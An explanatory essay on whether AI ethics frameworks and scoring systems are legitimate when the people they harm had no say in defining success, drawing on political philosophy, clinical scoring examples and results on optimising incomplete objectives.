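# Can an AI ethics framework be legitimate if the people it harms had no say in defining its success?

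## AI ethics frameworks, success criteria and legitimacy

An AI ethics framework is a set of principles, rules, tests or scores that people use to decide whether an AI system behaves acceptably. Every framework has success criteria, which define the goal, how to measure it, and what level is good enough. Often the criteria amount to a score, which the system's makers then try to raise or design the system to raise.

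Affected people are all those whose interests an AI system helps or harms. The harmed group is the subset whom the system leaves worse off or puts at serious risk. Members of this group often have no say in the success criteria, and some critics conclude that the resulting framework has no rightful claim on them, whatever its authors intended. Defenders answer that a framework should be judged by its results, and that a competent team can work out what harms people without giving each of them a vote. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "framework", "success" and "legitimate" each have several meanings.

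### Kinds of framework

The loosest kind of AI ethics framework is a published list of principles. The Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group, name values that a system should honour but leave assessors to work out how to measure them. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) try to fill that gap. A company's specification of model behaviour is more closely tied to how the system works. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior".

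In an impact assessment, a team works through whom a system might affect and how. Using one such method, Z-Inspection, a large group of experts from different disciplines examined software that recognises cardiac arrests in emergency calls. They listed the people with a stake in the software and what those people valued, worked through scenarios of its use, and identified ethical, technical and legal problems.

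The remaining kinds produce numbers. A fairness metric compares how a system treats different groups. The standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It became the standard example after the news organisation ProPublica compared its false alarms by race. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) recounts that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a marking scheme. *MoReBench* (2025) uses one to test the moral reasoning of language models. Its markers weight each item in a rubric from −3, for an error that makes an answer actively harmful, to +3, for something an answer must include to avoid being fundamentally flawed.

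An allocation score ranks people for something scarce. In the United States, a Composite Allocation Score sets each candidate's priority for donor lungs. According to the federal Health Resources and Services Administration's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the score adds up points for survival on the waiting list, outcomes after transplant, the candidate's biology, patient access and the efficiency of placing the organ. The formula is a sum, not a learned model, but it shows unusually clearly what goes into a score.

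The harm from bad design varies a lot across these cases, from a benchmark that may mislead a laboratory about its own model to an allocation score that can keep a patient from getting a lung transplant.

### Six choices inside a success criterion

Nobody can use "the system must be fair" as a criterion until someone has made several further decisions. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp move from a broad concept to a specific conception of it, then to measurable attributes, then to the weights that combine them, and they want a separate justification for each step. Someone must also decide where to set the pass mark and who judges whether a system has reached it.

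Expert groups, legislators and company leaders usually name the values in an AI ethics framework. This is the easy part, since hardly anyone publicly opposes fairness or safety.

People start to gain or lose as soon as a value such as fairness is defined. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe two conceptions of fair insurance. Under "risk solidarity", everyone in the pool shares the risks equally, so a sick person and a healthy one pay the same premium. Under "chance solidarity", only people who face similar risks share the costs, so young drivers, who file more claims for crashes, can fairly pay more. Both are recognisable as fairness, but a young driver pays a different premium under each. Whoever builds or studies the system often makes the choice, sometimes with little justification. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that Buijsman's own earlier work on fairness took its definition from the philosopher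 John Rawls and defended the choice only by citing Rawls's influence.

The next choice is the measure, which is nearly always a proxy for what people care about. For a bank's lending software, it could be the rate at which each group gets loans, or the rate at which each group gets loans it later cannot repay. In virtually all cases no system can do best on every such metric at once, so someone has to choose, and the choice matters. In simulations that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite, a lender that equalised approval rates gave poorer groups many loans they could not afford, and in a substantial number of runs the defaults harmed those groups more than the extra credit helped them. Data scientists usually choose the measure, and convenience influences their choice because they have ready methods for training a model towards a statistical fairness metric, while training one to maximise borrowers'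 bank balances is harder.

The American lung score shows how much weights can matter. The transplant network that runs it, the OPTN, first set them partly through revealed-preference exercises, which infer how much people value each factor from the choices they make. These exercises gave 15% of the score to candidate biology and 20% to patient access, according to Valapour et al., who then simulated different weights for the rest. Later the network's board put more weight on placement efficiency and replaced two older scales, for travel and for proximity, with a single one based on the distance between the donor's hospital and the recipient's. HRSA explains that every other part of the score shrank in proportion, including points for children under twelve. The change was expected to shorten organs' journeys and simplify logistics. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objected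 in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* that the board had acted without a prior public comment period and despite unanimous opposition from the medical experts on its own lung committee.

A threshold determines whether a test result counts as a pass or a fail. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, advises evaluators to agree on thresholds while they design a test rather than argue about them once results are in. This is sensible, since a threshold that changes after the results are known is useless as a standard. But it also means that anyone absent from the design stage has no later chance to influence the threshold.

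Experts usually judge the results too. Under the same guide, they should reach consensus on whether a result crosses the threshold, and Z-Inspection relies on an expert panel throughout. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp don't object to the experts, but they ask what the experts base their choices on and how they would justify those choices to anyone else.

### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over people. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) begin from a society of free and equal individuals and ask why some of them may hold power over others. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who holds power from how that person uses it and for what ends. On this view, accuracy, efficiency and fairness describe how someone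 uses power, so they don't explain why that person should have it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who is hopeless with money. A gifted investor might manage the friend's savings far better but would still have no right to take them over.

A decision can be right without being legitimate. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Legitimacy* (2005) gives the example of a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin. The party who deserved to win will win half the time, but people would still call those decisions illegitimate. A decision can also be legitimate without being right, since a proper court's mistaken judgment can still bind.

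Legitimacy also differs from lawfulness, though lawyers sometimes use the two words interchangeably. *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (Fallon, 2005) treats legal legitimacy as one of three overlapping concepts, alongside sociological and moral legitimacy. President Truman had won an election, but people still disputed whether he had the legal authority to seize American steel mills during the Korean War. By contrast, the apartheid regime in South Africa had statutes, courts and police, but no right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt add that it could still be permissible for such a regime to enforce its law against murder, because preventing murder matters so much. The good result excuses that use of power but does not give the regime a right to rule.

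Acceptance is easy to mistake for legitimacy because social scientists define legitimacy as a kind of acceptance. In this sociological, or descriptive, sense, the sociologist Max Weber treated a regime as legitimate when its people believe in its authority. In the normative sense, legitimacy depends on whether the power is justified, and people can be wrong about that. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. The political theorist David Beetham took a position between the two, holding that power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, 2010).

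Philosophers disagree about how far legitimacy depends on good results. Philip Pettit separates the two completely, so that a state can impose a perfectly just order and still be illegitimate if it imposes it in the wrong way. Rawls thought that just institutions are always legitimate, though legitimate ones may be unjust. Joseph Raz tied legitimacy more closely to results. On his account, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgement. Anyone who agrees with Raz will think that doing a job well does much to earn the right to do it, and will find the story of the friend's savings less decisive than Stone and Mittelstadt do.

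Political scientists who study the European Union instead classify legitimacy by its source. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) distinguishes input legitimacy (citizens took part and the government responded to them), output legitimacy (the policy works) and "throughput" legitimacy (the procedure in between was accountable, transparent, inclusive and open). Scholars in this field often assume that inputs and outputs can trade off, so that good results make up for thin participation. Procedure is different, because a good process cannot make up for a bad policy or absent citizens, though a bad process can discredit both policy and participation. If inputs and outputs do trade off in AI frameworks, a company that excludes people might make up for it with good results.

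Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defends the sociological sense of legitimacy: a widespread belief, among the people subject to power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri agrees with Stone and Mittelstadt that good performance is not authorisation, and points to social media companies, which gave billions of people a way to publish and still faced a revolt over a handful of firms setting the rules for speech. But Abiri's solution is to win public recognition by making the rules in institutions that people already regard as speaking for them, explaining those rules in familiar forms, and giving people a real chance to challenge decisions. Normative accounts require something that belief cannot supply. Rost requires a justification in terms that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. Others require consent or democratic authorisation, which would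 make participation part of legitimacy itself.

In an experiment that Abiri cites, Fu, Xu and Zhang found that Chinese respondents saw policies as more legitimate when those policies had a legal form, even without rights guarantees or independent courts, and even when the policy was censorship of online speech. Abiri takes this as evidence that legal form builds recognition, but warns that recognition based on form alone is fragile and that organisations can stage it. A normative theorist will take the same result as evidence that recognition is a poor guide to anyone's rights. Stone and Mittelstadt expect it to be an especially poor guide with automated systems, which look objective, are often trade secrets, and become so much a part of daily life that people stop questioning them.

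For a harmed group, normative legitimacy (whether a framework is justified) has to come before recognition (whether people believe it is legitimate). Most people can believe a framework is legitimate when the few it harms do not, so a company could win recognition by explaining itself well to everyone else. Recognition still matters a great deal to whether a framework survives.

### Why a company's framework might need legitimacy

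States can jail people, but a software company mostly sells products that customers are free not to buy. On this view, a company's ethics framework is a form of quality control, and demanding that it be legitimate is a category mistake.

The idea that people can walk away from a system they dislike fits a photo filter, but it fits poorly where automated systems decide on loans, jobs, school places or bail. A defendant cannot choose a courthouse that uses a different risk tool. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people on the margins of society have the fewest alternatives in general, so the freedom to walk away is weakest for those most likely to need it. Private firms also gain power that others used to hold. When courts adopted COMPAS, its developer, Northpointe, gained an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state.

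Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automation needs fresh legitimation when it creates a new relation of power, either because a new party is making the decisions or because an existing one can now do something it could not do before. They do not conclude that every company needs a mandate for every algorithm, since an employer that screens applicants, or an insurer that sets premiums, may already act under laws that a legitimate government passed. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich had objected that AI mostly enters systems that are already coercive, and so raises no new demand for legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the amount of coercion does not matter if the parties or the kind of power have changed. The reply seems right about COMPAS, but it is harder to apply to more ordinary software, because almost any new software changes somebody's power a little, and they do not say how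 much change makes fresh legitimation necessary.

Companies that write general rules for AI models raise the issue on a larger scale. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that when Anthropic drafts the principles that govern its model, it asks the public to trust it with political choices. Appeals panels and published reasons help with how a company uses such power, but they do not explain why the company should have it, as Abiri's later article observes of Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

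### A clinic that double-books

Imagine a clinic where many patients miss their appointments. It buys a booking tool that predicts who will not turn up and puts two such patients into a single slot. If one comes, the slot is filled. If both come, one of them waits. The managers judge the tool by the share of slots filled, which rises. The clinic sees more people, including some who would otherwise have waited weeks. The double-booked patients spend longer in the waiting room than everyone else, and nobody asked them about it.

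The clinic's case includes all six choices. The value is access to care, which the clinic defines as avoiding wasted appointments and measures by filled slots. It gives that measure all the weight and doesn't count time in the waiting room. The managers set the target and decide whether the tool has met it.

The clinic is invented, but it resembles real ones. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a prediction tool that uses "strategic double booking" to avoid disruption and keep the clinic's costs down. Shour, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors*, report on a system in use at the Marshfield Clinic in rural Wisconsin. It scores each coming appointment from 0 to 1 for the risk that the patient will miss it, and flags those above 0.4, a cut-off that a workgroup chose in discussion with "business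 subject experts". On the test data it flagged 60,844 appointments, and patients came to 50,205 of them. The clinic allows for this by recommending only one extra booking for every six flagged appointments, with at most two a day for each provider. The early feedback came from providers and administrators and was broadly positive.

Scheduling systems that count patients' waiting time can still make some groups wait longer than others. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied systems whose objective combined patients' waiting time with the provider's overtime and idle time. Using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments, they found that these systems made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. When they changed the objective to minimise the wait of whichever racial group would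 wait longest, the gap disappeared at a similar overall cost. The new objective came from the research team, one of whose members worked at the Black Women's Health Imperative, an advocacy organisation.

The invented clinic has an undisputed right to run its own appointment book, but the tool also lets it sort patients by their predicted behavior and make some wait longer to make up for others' absences. Suppose this breaks no law, most patients are content, and the clinic treats more people than before. Does it have the right to use a score to decide who waits, if the people who wait had no part in defining that score?

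## The argument that a score does not protect people who had no part in defining it

Advocates of participatory AI, who want the public to have more say in the design and governance of AI systems, think it is a serious fault to leave out people like the clinic's double-booked patients. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) wants developers to begin with the people a system is most likely to harm, because their input leads to specific changes that protect everyone else as well. *The Right to AI* (2025) also draws on democratic theory to argue that citizens should be able to deliberate on the objectives of algorithms that affect their loans, university places and the political content they see. Stated formally, the argument has six steps.

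1. To protect a group is to guard its actual interests securely.
2. A system that optimises a score guards only what the score counts, at the weight the score gives it.
3. A score defined without the group does not securely count the group's interests.
4. So the system is not protecting the group.
5. A framework that holds power over people in the name of protecting them is legitimate only if it does protect them.
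6. So the framework is not legitimate.

Premise 2 is close to a truism about optimisation. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a high score on one value can hide a severe failure on another when designers add the scores into a single number. A system can therefore sacrifice a group's interests for gains elsewhere, even when the total score includes those interests.

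But premise 2 is about a system, and the conclusion is about a framework, which may also include laws, appeals and staff who notice problems. A receptionist at the clinic can let a double-booked patient with a feverish child go first, even though the tool's score doesn't count this. So the argument works only if nothing else in the framework makes up for what the score leaves out. That's a fair assumption for a chatbot that answers millions of people unsupervised, but a poor one for a tool that advises a nurse.

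Premise 5 covers only frameworks whose owners justify their power by the protection they provide, such as a company's rules on what a chatbot may tell a suicidal teenager. An employer who screens job applicants with a score doesn't usually claim to be protecting the applicants, so anyone who objects to that score needs a different argument. Premise 5 also makes protection necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient, which is consistent with Abiri's point that good performance is not authorisation.

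Most of the dispute is over premise 3. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of it in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he argued that people's interests are secure only when they can stand up for those interests themselves. Without its natural defenders, he wrote, "the interest of the excluded is always in danger of being overlooked". He thought this was true even when rulers meant well. He believed that the Parliament of his day sincerely wanted to help the working classes and often gave up money to do so. Yet hardly any of its leading members doubted that employers were entirely right about strikes, because no one in Parliament looked at the matter as a worker would.

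Premise 3 claims more than that people are at risk. It depends on the word "securely", which covers two different things. Protection can be insecure because it came about by luck, or because it will last only as long as the people in charge mean well. Advocates make very different arguments depending on which they have in mind, and some are not really thinking about protection at all.

### Three ways to read the argument

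On the error reading, exclusion matters because it makes mistakes likely. Designers who never talk to a group will tend to miscount its interests, so their score will tend to fail it. "Securely" here means reliably, and premise 3 is a factual generalisation. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish the claim that a say typically leaves people better off from the claim that it would do so in some particular case. The second claim is easier to establish, but it can be used to condemn only one framework at a time. Either way, they argue, showing that experts might be biased isn't enough. Someone has to estimate the size of that risk and show that a democratic process would do better, even though people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. The error reading therefore supports a weaker conclusion than step 6,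 namely that a framework that excluded the people it harms probably fails to protect them, and that its owners should have to show otherwise.

On the entitlement reading, excluding people wrongs them even when the score is perfect, much as a gifted investor would wrong a friend by taking over the friend's savings. This reading doesn't need premises 1 to 4, because it no longer matters whether the system protects anyone, and it replaces premise 5 with the principle that power over people is legitimate only if they had a say in it. Whether people have such a right is a separate dispute, but Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for it is about coercion. Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its makers think eating meat is wrong. The makers coerce nobody who can easily buy meat another way, but if the assistant became the only practical way to shop, they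 would be coercing every user who disagreed with them.

On the constitutive reading, having a say is part of being protected, so nobody can fully protect competent adults without giving them a say. The argument then depends entirely on premise 1. One can defend that premise by counting deciding for oneself among the "actual interests" that protection must guard, or by holding that nothing is secure if it depends on someone else's goodwill. Either defense makes premise 3 true almost by definition, so a record of excellent results would not refute it.

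An advocate can easily switch between these readings. They may defend premise 3 with a list of scores that missed something important, then take premise 1 in the demanding sense, in which no outsider's score could ever be secure. The list shows only that excluded groups often go unprotected. To show that they always do, the advocate needs an argument about what protection is. Two obvious sources for one are the debate over paternalism and the republican theory of freedom.

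### Paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* says that someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will promote that person's good. A government does this when it makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety. A chatbot's maker does it if it stops adults, purely for their own good, from reading about extreme fasting. The double-booking clinic's practice may well be worse, but it isn't paternalistic, because the clinic makes some patients wait for the benefit of other patients and its own efficiency.

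*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, so that acting with indifference to a person's values can count even when it isn't against the person's will. By that definition, a team that takes a decision away from people for their own good, without ever finding out what they value, is acting paternalistically even if nobody objects.

Some kinds of paternalism are easier to defend than others. Mill would have stopped a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge, but only to make sure he knew about the damage. On that view, the chatbot's maker could show a warning about fasting but could not block the page. Philosophers also distinguish interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. Making people wear seat belts serves an end they already have if they prefer safety to convenience, but forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who really would rather feel the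 wind overrides his. Similarly, a toxicologist who tells residents what lead does to a child's brain is correcting their beliefs about the facts, while a designer who decides how much pain patients should accept for an extra month of life is choosing their ends, which medical training does not give the designer the authority to do.

If a person's good consists of health, income and a long life, researchers can measure whether interference left that person better off. But if it also includes making one's own decisions, the interference is itself a loss, which a score that counts only health and income leaves out. This supports the constitutive reading, but only to a limited extent, because a person can lose some autonomy and still gain overall. It is also an odd argument for participation, because a patient with one vote among ten thousand on how a score works still doesn't decide what happens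 to that patient. Anyone who cares mainly about autonomy should want the right to opt out more than a vote on the score.

### Depending on someone else's goodwill

The other defence of the constitutive reading comes from republicanism, a political tradition that runs from ancient Rome to the revolutions in England, America and France. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view of freedom. For Berlin, people choose freely when nobody has closed any of the doors in front of them, including ones they don't want to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper, who could shut any of the doors at will but happens not to. People can still go wherever they like, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this power domination, and thinks freedom is its absence.

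The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a master who mostly leaves his slaves alone, though the law would let him whip them on a whim. If freedom is only the absence of interference, these slaves are largely free, which many people find hard to believe. Pettit's modern examples are a wife whose husband has legal powers that she lacks, and an employee whose boss can fire her at will. Having a kind husband or boss improves these women's lives but does not make them free.

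A company that writes a good score but keeps the sole power to rewrite it can remove the protection the score gives whenever it chooses. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and finds the problem especially serious with multinational technology companies, because national governments struggle to hold them to account.

Pettit's remedy, however, does not involve everyone in writing every rule. People are free when they can look others in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference, and ordinary law does much to make this possible by letting workers unionise, consumers sue and spouses divorce. The state that makes those laws could dominate people too, so they need to control it through elections, courts, the media and protest. Pettit prefers to have appointed officials run the courts, compile statistics and set interest rates, as long as they work transparently and answer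 for what they do, because elections would tempt them to please a faction. People who lose out under such a system should be able to put it down to tough luck and not to a hostile or indifferent will.

If Pettit is right, premise 3 needs rewording. A group can be secure under a score it did not help define if it shares control over the people who defined it and can challenge what they do. But Pettit writes about a society's "adult, able-minded, relatively permanent residents", which leaves out several of the groups that most need protection.

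### Cases that test the argument

Scores have helped newborns a great deal, even though newborns cannot help to define them. NewYork-Presbyterian's *It Happened Here* recounts that hospital staff used to label many small, blue newborns as stillborn and leave them to die. Around 1950 the anaesthesiologist Virginia Apgar devised a score to make doctors pay attention to these babies. *The Apgar score and race* (Jackson, 2025) explains that it gives up to two points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. Apgar also used the score to judge doctors' techniques. Babies born by caesarean averaged 8.0 when the mother had a spinal anaesthetic and 5.0 when she had a general one.

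There is stronger evidence for a more recent score. In a trial at nine American hospitals, researchers randomly assigned 3,003 very small premature infants to monitoring with or without a display of their risk of infection, calculated from their heartbeats. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* (King, Carlo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8.1% of the infants with the display died, compared with 10.2% of the others. King works for the monitor's manufacturer. In *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, the trial's investigators add that the display was the only intervention, with no alarms and no required response. Doctors and nurses had to decide how to act on the score, but it helped to protect, in the ordinary sense of the word, infants who had no part in defining it.

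The Apgar score is a messier case. It gave full marks for colour to babies who were pink all over, a description that fits many healthy Black newborns poorly. The *Systematic review of Apgar scores & cyanosis* found that Black newborns were more likely to get low scores but that, among newborns with low scores, Black newborns had lower odds of dying than white ones. This would be expected if some of their low scores were misleading, but it doesn't prove that they were. Jackson thinks the wording matters little in the delivery room, where a single point should not change anyone's treatment, and is more troubled by how the scores were used afterwards. Apgar discouraged people from using them to predict neurological problems in individual children, but people did so anyway. One study, mostly of Black youths in Philadelphia, treated low scores combined with mothers' smoking as a cause of later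 crime. Professional bodies have warned against such misuse since 1986. The score served babies well as long as people used it as Apgar intended, but neither the babies nor their parents could control how others used it, which is what Pettit worries about.

Unlike newborns, unconscious patients once had values of their own. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key decisions come up. Normally a relative or other surrogate must then choose what the patient would have chosen, a rule that *Paediatric Preference Prediction* links to respect for the patient's former autonomy. Surrogates often guess wrong. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a plan to train language models on a patient's own data to predict the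 choice instead. A prototype by other researchers was right up to 70.6% of the time, at least as good as typical estimates for human surrogates. An accurate prediction may serve the patient well, but the patient has no control over it. Earp and colleagues pass on a suggestion that would give patients a say while they are still well, by having the model draft instructions for them to correct and approve.

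Animals can never have a say in defining a score. If protection required a say, a law against beating dogs would protect no dog. A republican theorist might answer that dogs are still insecure, since they depend entirely on human goodwill. That's true, but a good law and honest inspectors make dogs much safer, and a definition of protection that leaves out that difference isn't much use.

Nobody can taste lead in drinking water, and parents cannot tell by looking at a child what a given dose will do, so toxicologists can study its effects without their help. But if the harm shrinks gradually with the dose, so that no limit above zero is quite harmless, then whoever sets the limit is also deciding how much harm to accept to save the cost of new pipes, and toxicology cannot settle that.

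Suppose a designer picks the weights for a hospital triage score at random and happens to match exactly what patients need. The patients do well, but the designer would have picked the same weights if their needs had been different, so the process did not protect them, as Premise 1 correctly implies. The problem, however, is that the designer guessed. A designer who studied patients carefully, tested the score and corrected it when it failed would not be relying on luck, even if no patient sat on the committee.

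Suppose the double-booking clinic adds waiting time to its score and, without asking anyone, finds an arrangement that leaves every patient better off. On the error reading, there is nothing left to object to. On the entitlement reading, the clinic wrongs its patients only if they had a right to a say in how it schedules appointments, and the coercion argument for that right is weak if there is another clinic nearby. A republican will point out that the managers could drop waiting time from the score next month. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Pettit is concerned with basic liberties, and with people whose urgent needs leave them at someone else's mercy. Waiting an extra twenty minutes for a check-up doesn't put anyone in that position, but kidney failure does if no other clinic within a hundred miles can treat it.

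### When inclusion and protection come apart

A group can have a say without getting protection, and can get protection without having a say.

| | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Patients who approve instructions in advance, if their doctors follow them | Minorities whose views developers collect and then average away |
| Excluded | Premature infants whose doctors could see a risk score | Women in childbirth, whose pain and recovery no score counted |

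The example of women in childbirth comes from Gawande's *The Score* (2006). Once hospitals had a score for the baby's condition, the mother's pain, blood loss and recovery time seemed to matter little by comparison, because hospitals had no measure of how she did beyond whether she survived. She could have told them how she was doing, which the baby could not. Gawande's remedy was to create more scores, including a ten-point one for surgery.

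Averaging people's judgments can fail even those who took part. Bao and colleagues describe developers who collect many people's judgments of a model's answers, then go with the majority or throw out the examples on which people disagree. A minority can contribute to every round and still get a model that fails them. Young sees a similar risk in consulting a random sample of the public, because the opinions of people with little at stake can dilute the concerns of those with the most at stake.

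The case of the premature infants refutes the error reading as a universal claim. It remains plausible as a claim about typical cases, especially where a group can speak for itself and knows things that outsiders would struggle to measure. Mothers in childbirth fit that description, but people drinking from lead pipes mostly don't, at least on the question of what lead does to them.

The constitutive reading can't be universal either, since doctors and laws protect infants and animals. It can hold for all competent adults when the power affects something important to them, but only if one accepts Pettit's account of freedom. Even then, it requires that they have control over the people who define the score, which is less than having a part in defining it. Someone who prefers Berlin's account will see only a risk that the goodwill might end, and will still have to argue about how likely that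 is.

The entitlement reading can apply to everyone capable of taking part, because no good result could count against it. But it reaches step 6 without step 4, so its defenders have to give up the claim that the score fails to protect people. They can still object that the benevolent clinic had no right to decide alone, but not that its patients came to any harm.

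## How optimising a score harms people through what it leaves out

According to the error reading, a score will tend to fail people who had no part in defining it. It can fail them only if it misses something they need. The number may be a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted to measure. Or it may track one good thing accurately and leave out another, so that a system optimising the score takes time, money or attention away from what was left out.

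### Proxies and validity

Nobody can directly observe how much care a patient needs or how good a teacher is. Social scientists call such things constructs and measure them through observable proxies. A school district, for instance, may judge teachers by how much their pupils' test scores change. Jacobs and Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that many of the harms researchers discuss as unfairness in computer systems result directly from a mismatch between the construct and its proxy.

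Britain's Universal Credit system, for example, worked out a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in the month after the person applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. The designers had people on low incomes in mind, since the system existed to help them, but assumed that the wages deposited in a month equalled one month's pay.

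A reliable measure gives the same result when what it measures hasn't changed. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' progress gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though he is unlikely to have improved that much.

A measure is valid to the extent that it captures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, including whether the measure covers everything relevant. COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, does badly on this aspect because it counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending, which misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Two other useful checks are whether a score reflects something it shouldn't, such as race, and whether it predicts related facts outside its formula. Comparing a new score with older ones is riskier.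 COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that treat arrests as crimes, and the agreement would hide their shared flaw. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge the quality of text, and agreement between two such judges could mislead in the same way.

Outsiders can run most of these checks from records, without talking to anyone the score affects. But they can't use records to settle what "fairness" ought to mean or what "need" should include. Jacobs and Wallach think such disputes are about values and that people should argue them openly on those terms, because those most likely to be affected find it harder to join in once the dispute becomes mathematical.

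### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) cites a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four ways this can happen. A school that promotes the teachers with this year's highest scores will pick some who were merely lucky. A clinic may be right to fill more of its empty slots, but continue until it has no room for emergencies. Cooling a thermometer doesn't cure a fever, because the reading is an effect of the illness, not its cause. Staff whose bonuses depend on filled slots may start recording missed appointments as visits.

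The law applies when someone puts pressure on the number. The monitors that displayed premature babies' risk of infection created little such pressure, because doctors and nurses didn't have to respond to the number.

### Why the clinic's best score is bad for its patients

Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more exact result using a model with one person and one robot. The person cares about *L* features of the world, called attributes, and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't keep raising all the attributes at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a score that counts only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot raises that score as high as it can.

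Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources for something the score counts, so the process wouldn't have settled.

Now suppose the double-booking clinic has 100 units of staff effort to divide between filling slots (*x*) and keeping waits short (*y*), and patients' total welfare is √*x* + √*y*. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on either goal helps less than the one before. The managers' score is *x* alone.

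| Effort on filled slots (the score) | Effort on short waits | Patients' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the managers are right to push for filled slots, because the score and the patients' welfare rise together. When the score reaches 80, welfare has fallen back to its starting level. Between 50 and 100, the score doubles and welfare falls from 14.1 to 10. A pilot that ended at a score of 50 would have revealed no problem, and the managers could reasonably have taken it as evidence that the score worked.

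Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has only one person in it, so it can't show one group gaining at another's expense, but the clinic example can. If √*x* is the welfare of patients who get seen sooner and √*y* is the welfare of the double-booked patients, the double-booked patients lose from the first step. Their welfare falls from 8.9 to 7.1 while the other patients' welfare rises from 4.5 to 7.1, so total welfare improves at their expense.

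The theorem holds no matter who writes the score. If the double-booked patients set the score and counted only short waits, the clinic's staff would end up putting all 100 units into shortening waits and none into filling slots, and welfare would again be 10. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but includes only two of these in the score. Whichever two the designer picks, overall welfare eventually falls below its starting level. So having a say in writing the score doesn't solve the problem if the score still can't include everything that matters.

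A second theorem shows that optimising an incomplete score will push welfare below any level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, for every welfare level *u*, the set of possible states of the world that are at least as good as *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Second, an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, which tends to happen when there are diminishing returns or rising costs. The clinic avoids unlimited harm only because its staff can't put less than zero effort into short waits.

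A score can also go wrong by giving a little credit to something that is only a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward, *M*, when it reaches its real goal, but must then spend a very long time receiving nothing. Suppose the score also gives *M*/20 for staying at an intermediate point on the way. The agent then gets the best average score by staying there and never reaching the goal. This constructed example proves that a small error can be disastrous, but not that small errors usually are.

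### When the omitted good is safe

All these results rest on assumptions, and many ordinary protections work by making those assumptions false. Suppose a regulation requires the clinic to spend at least 30 units on short waits. The highest score it can reach is then 70, where welfare is 13.8, slightly higher than at the start. This works even if the managers don't care about waits and their score doesn't include them.

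Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version, in which the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. With a suitable score for the remaining attributes, any increase in the score then also increases welfare. But this is hard to build, because the designer has to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

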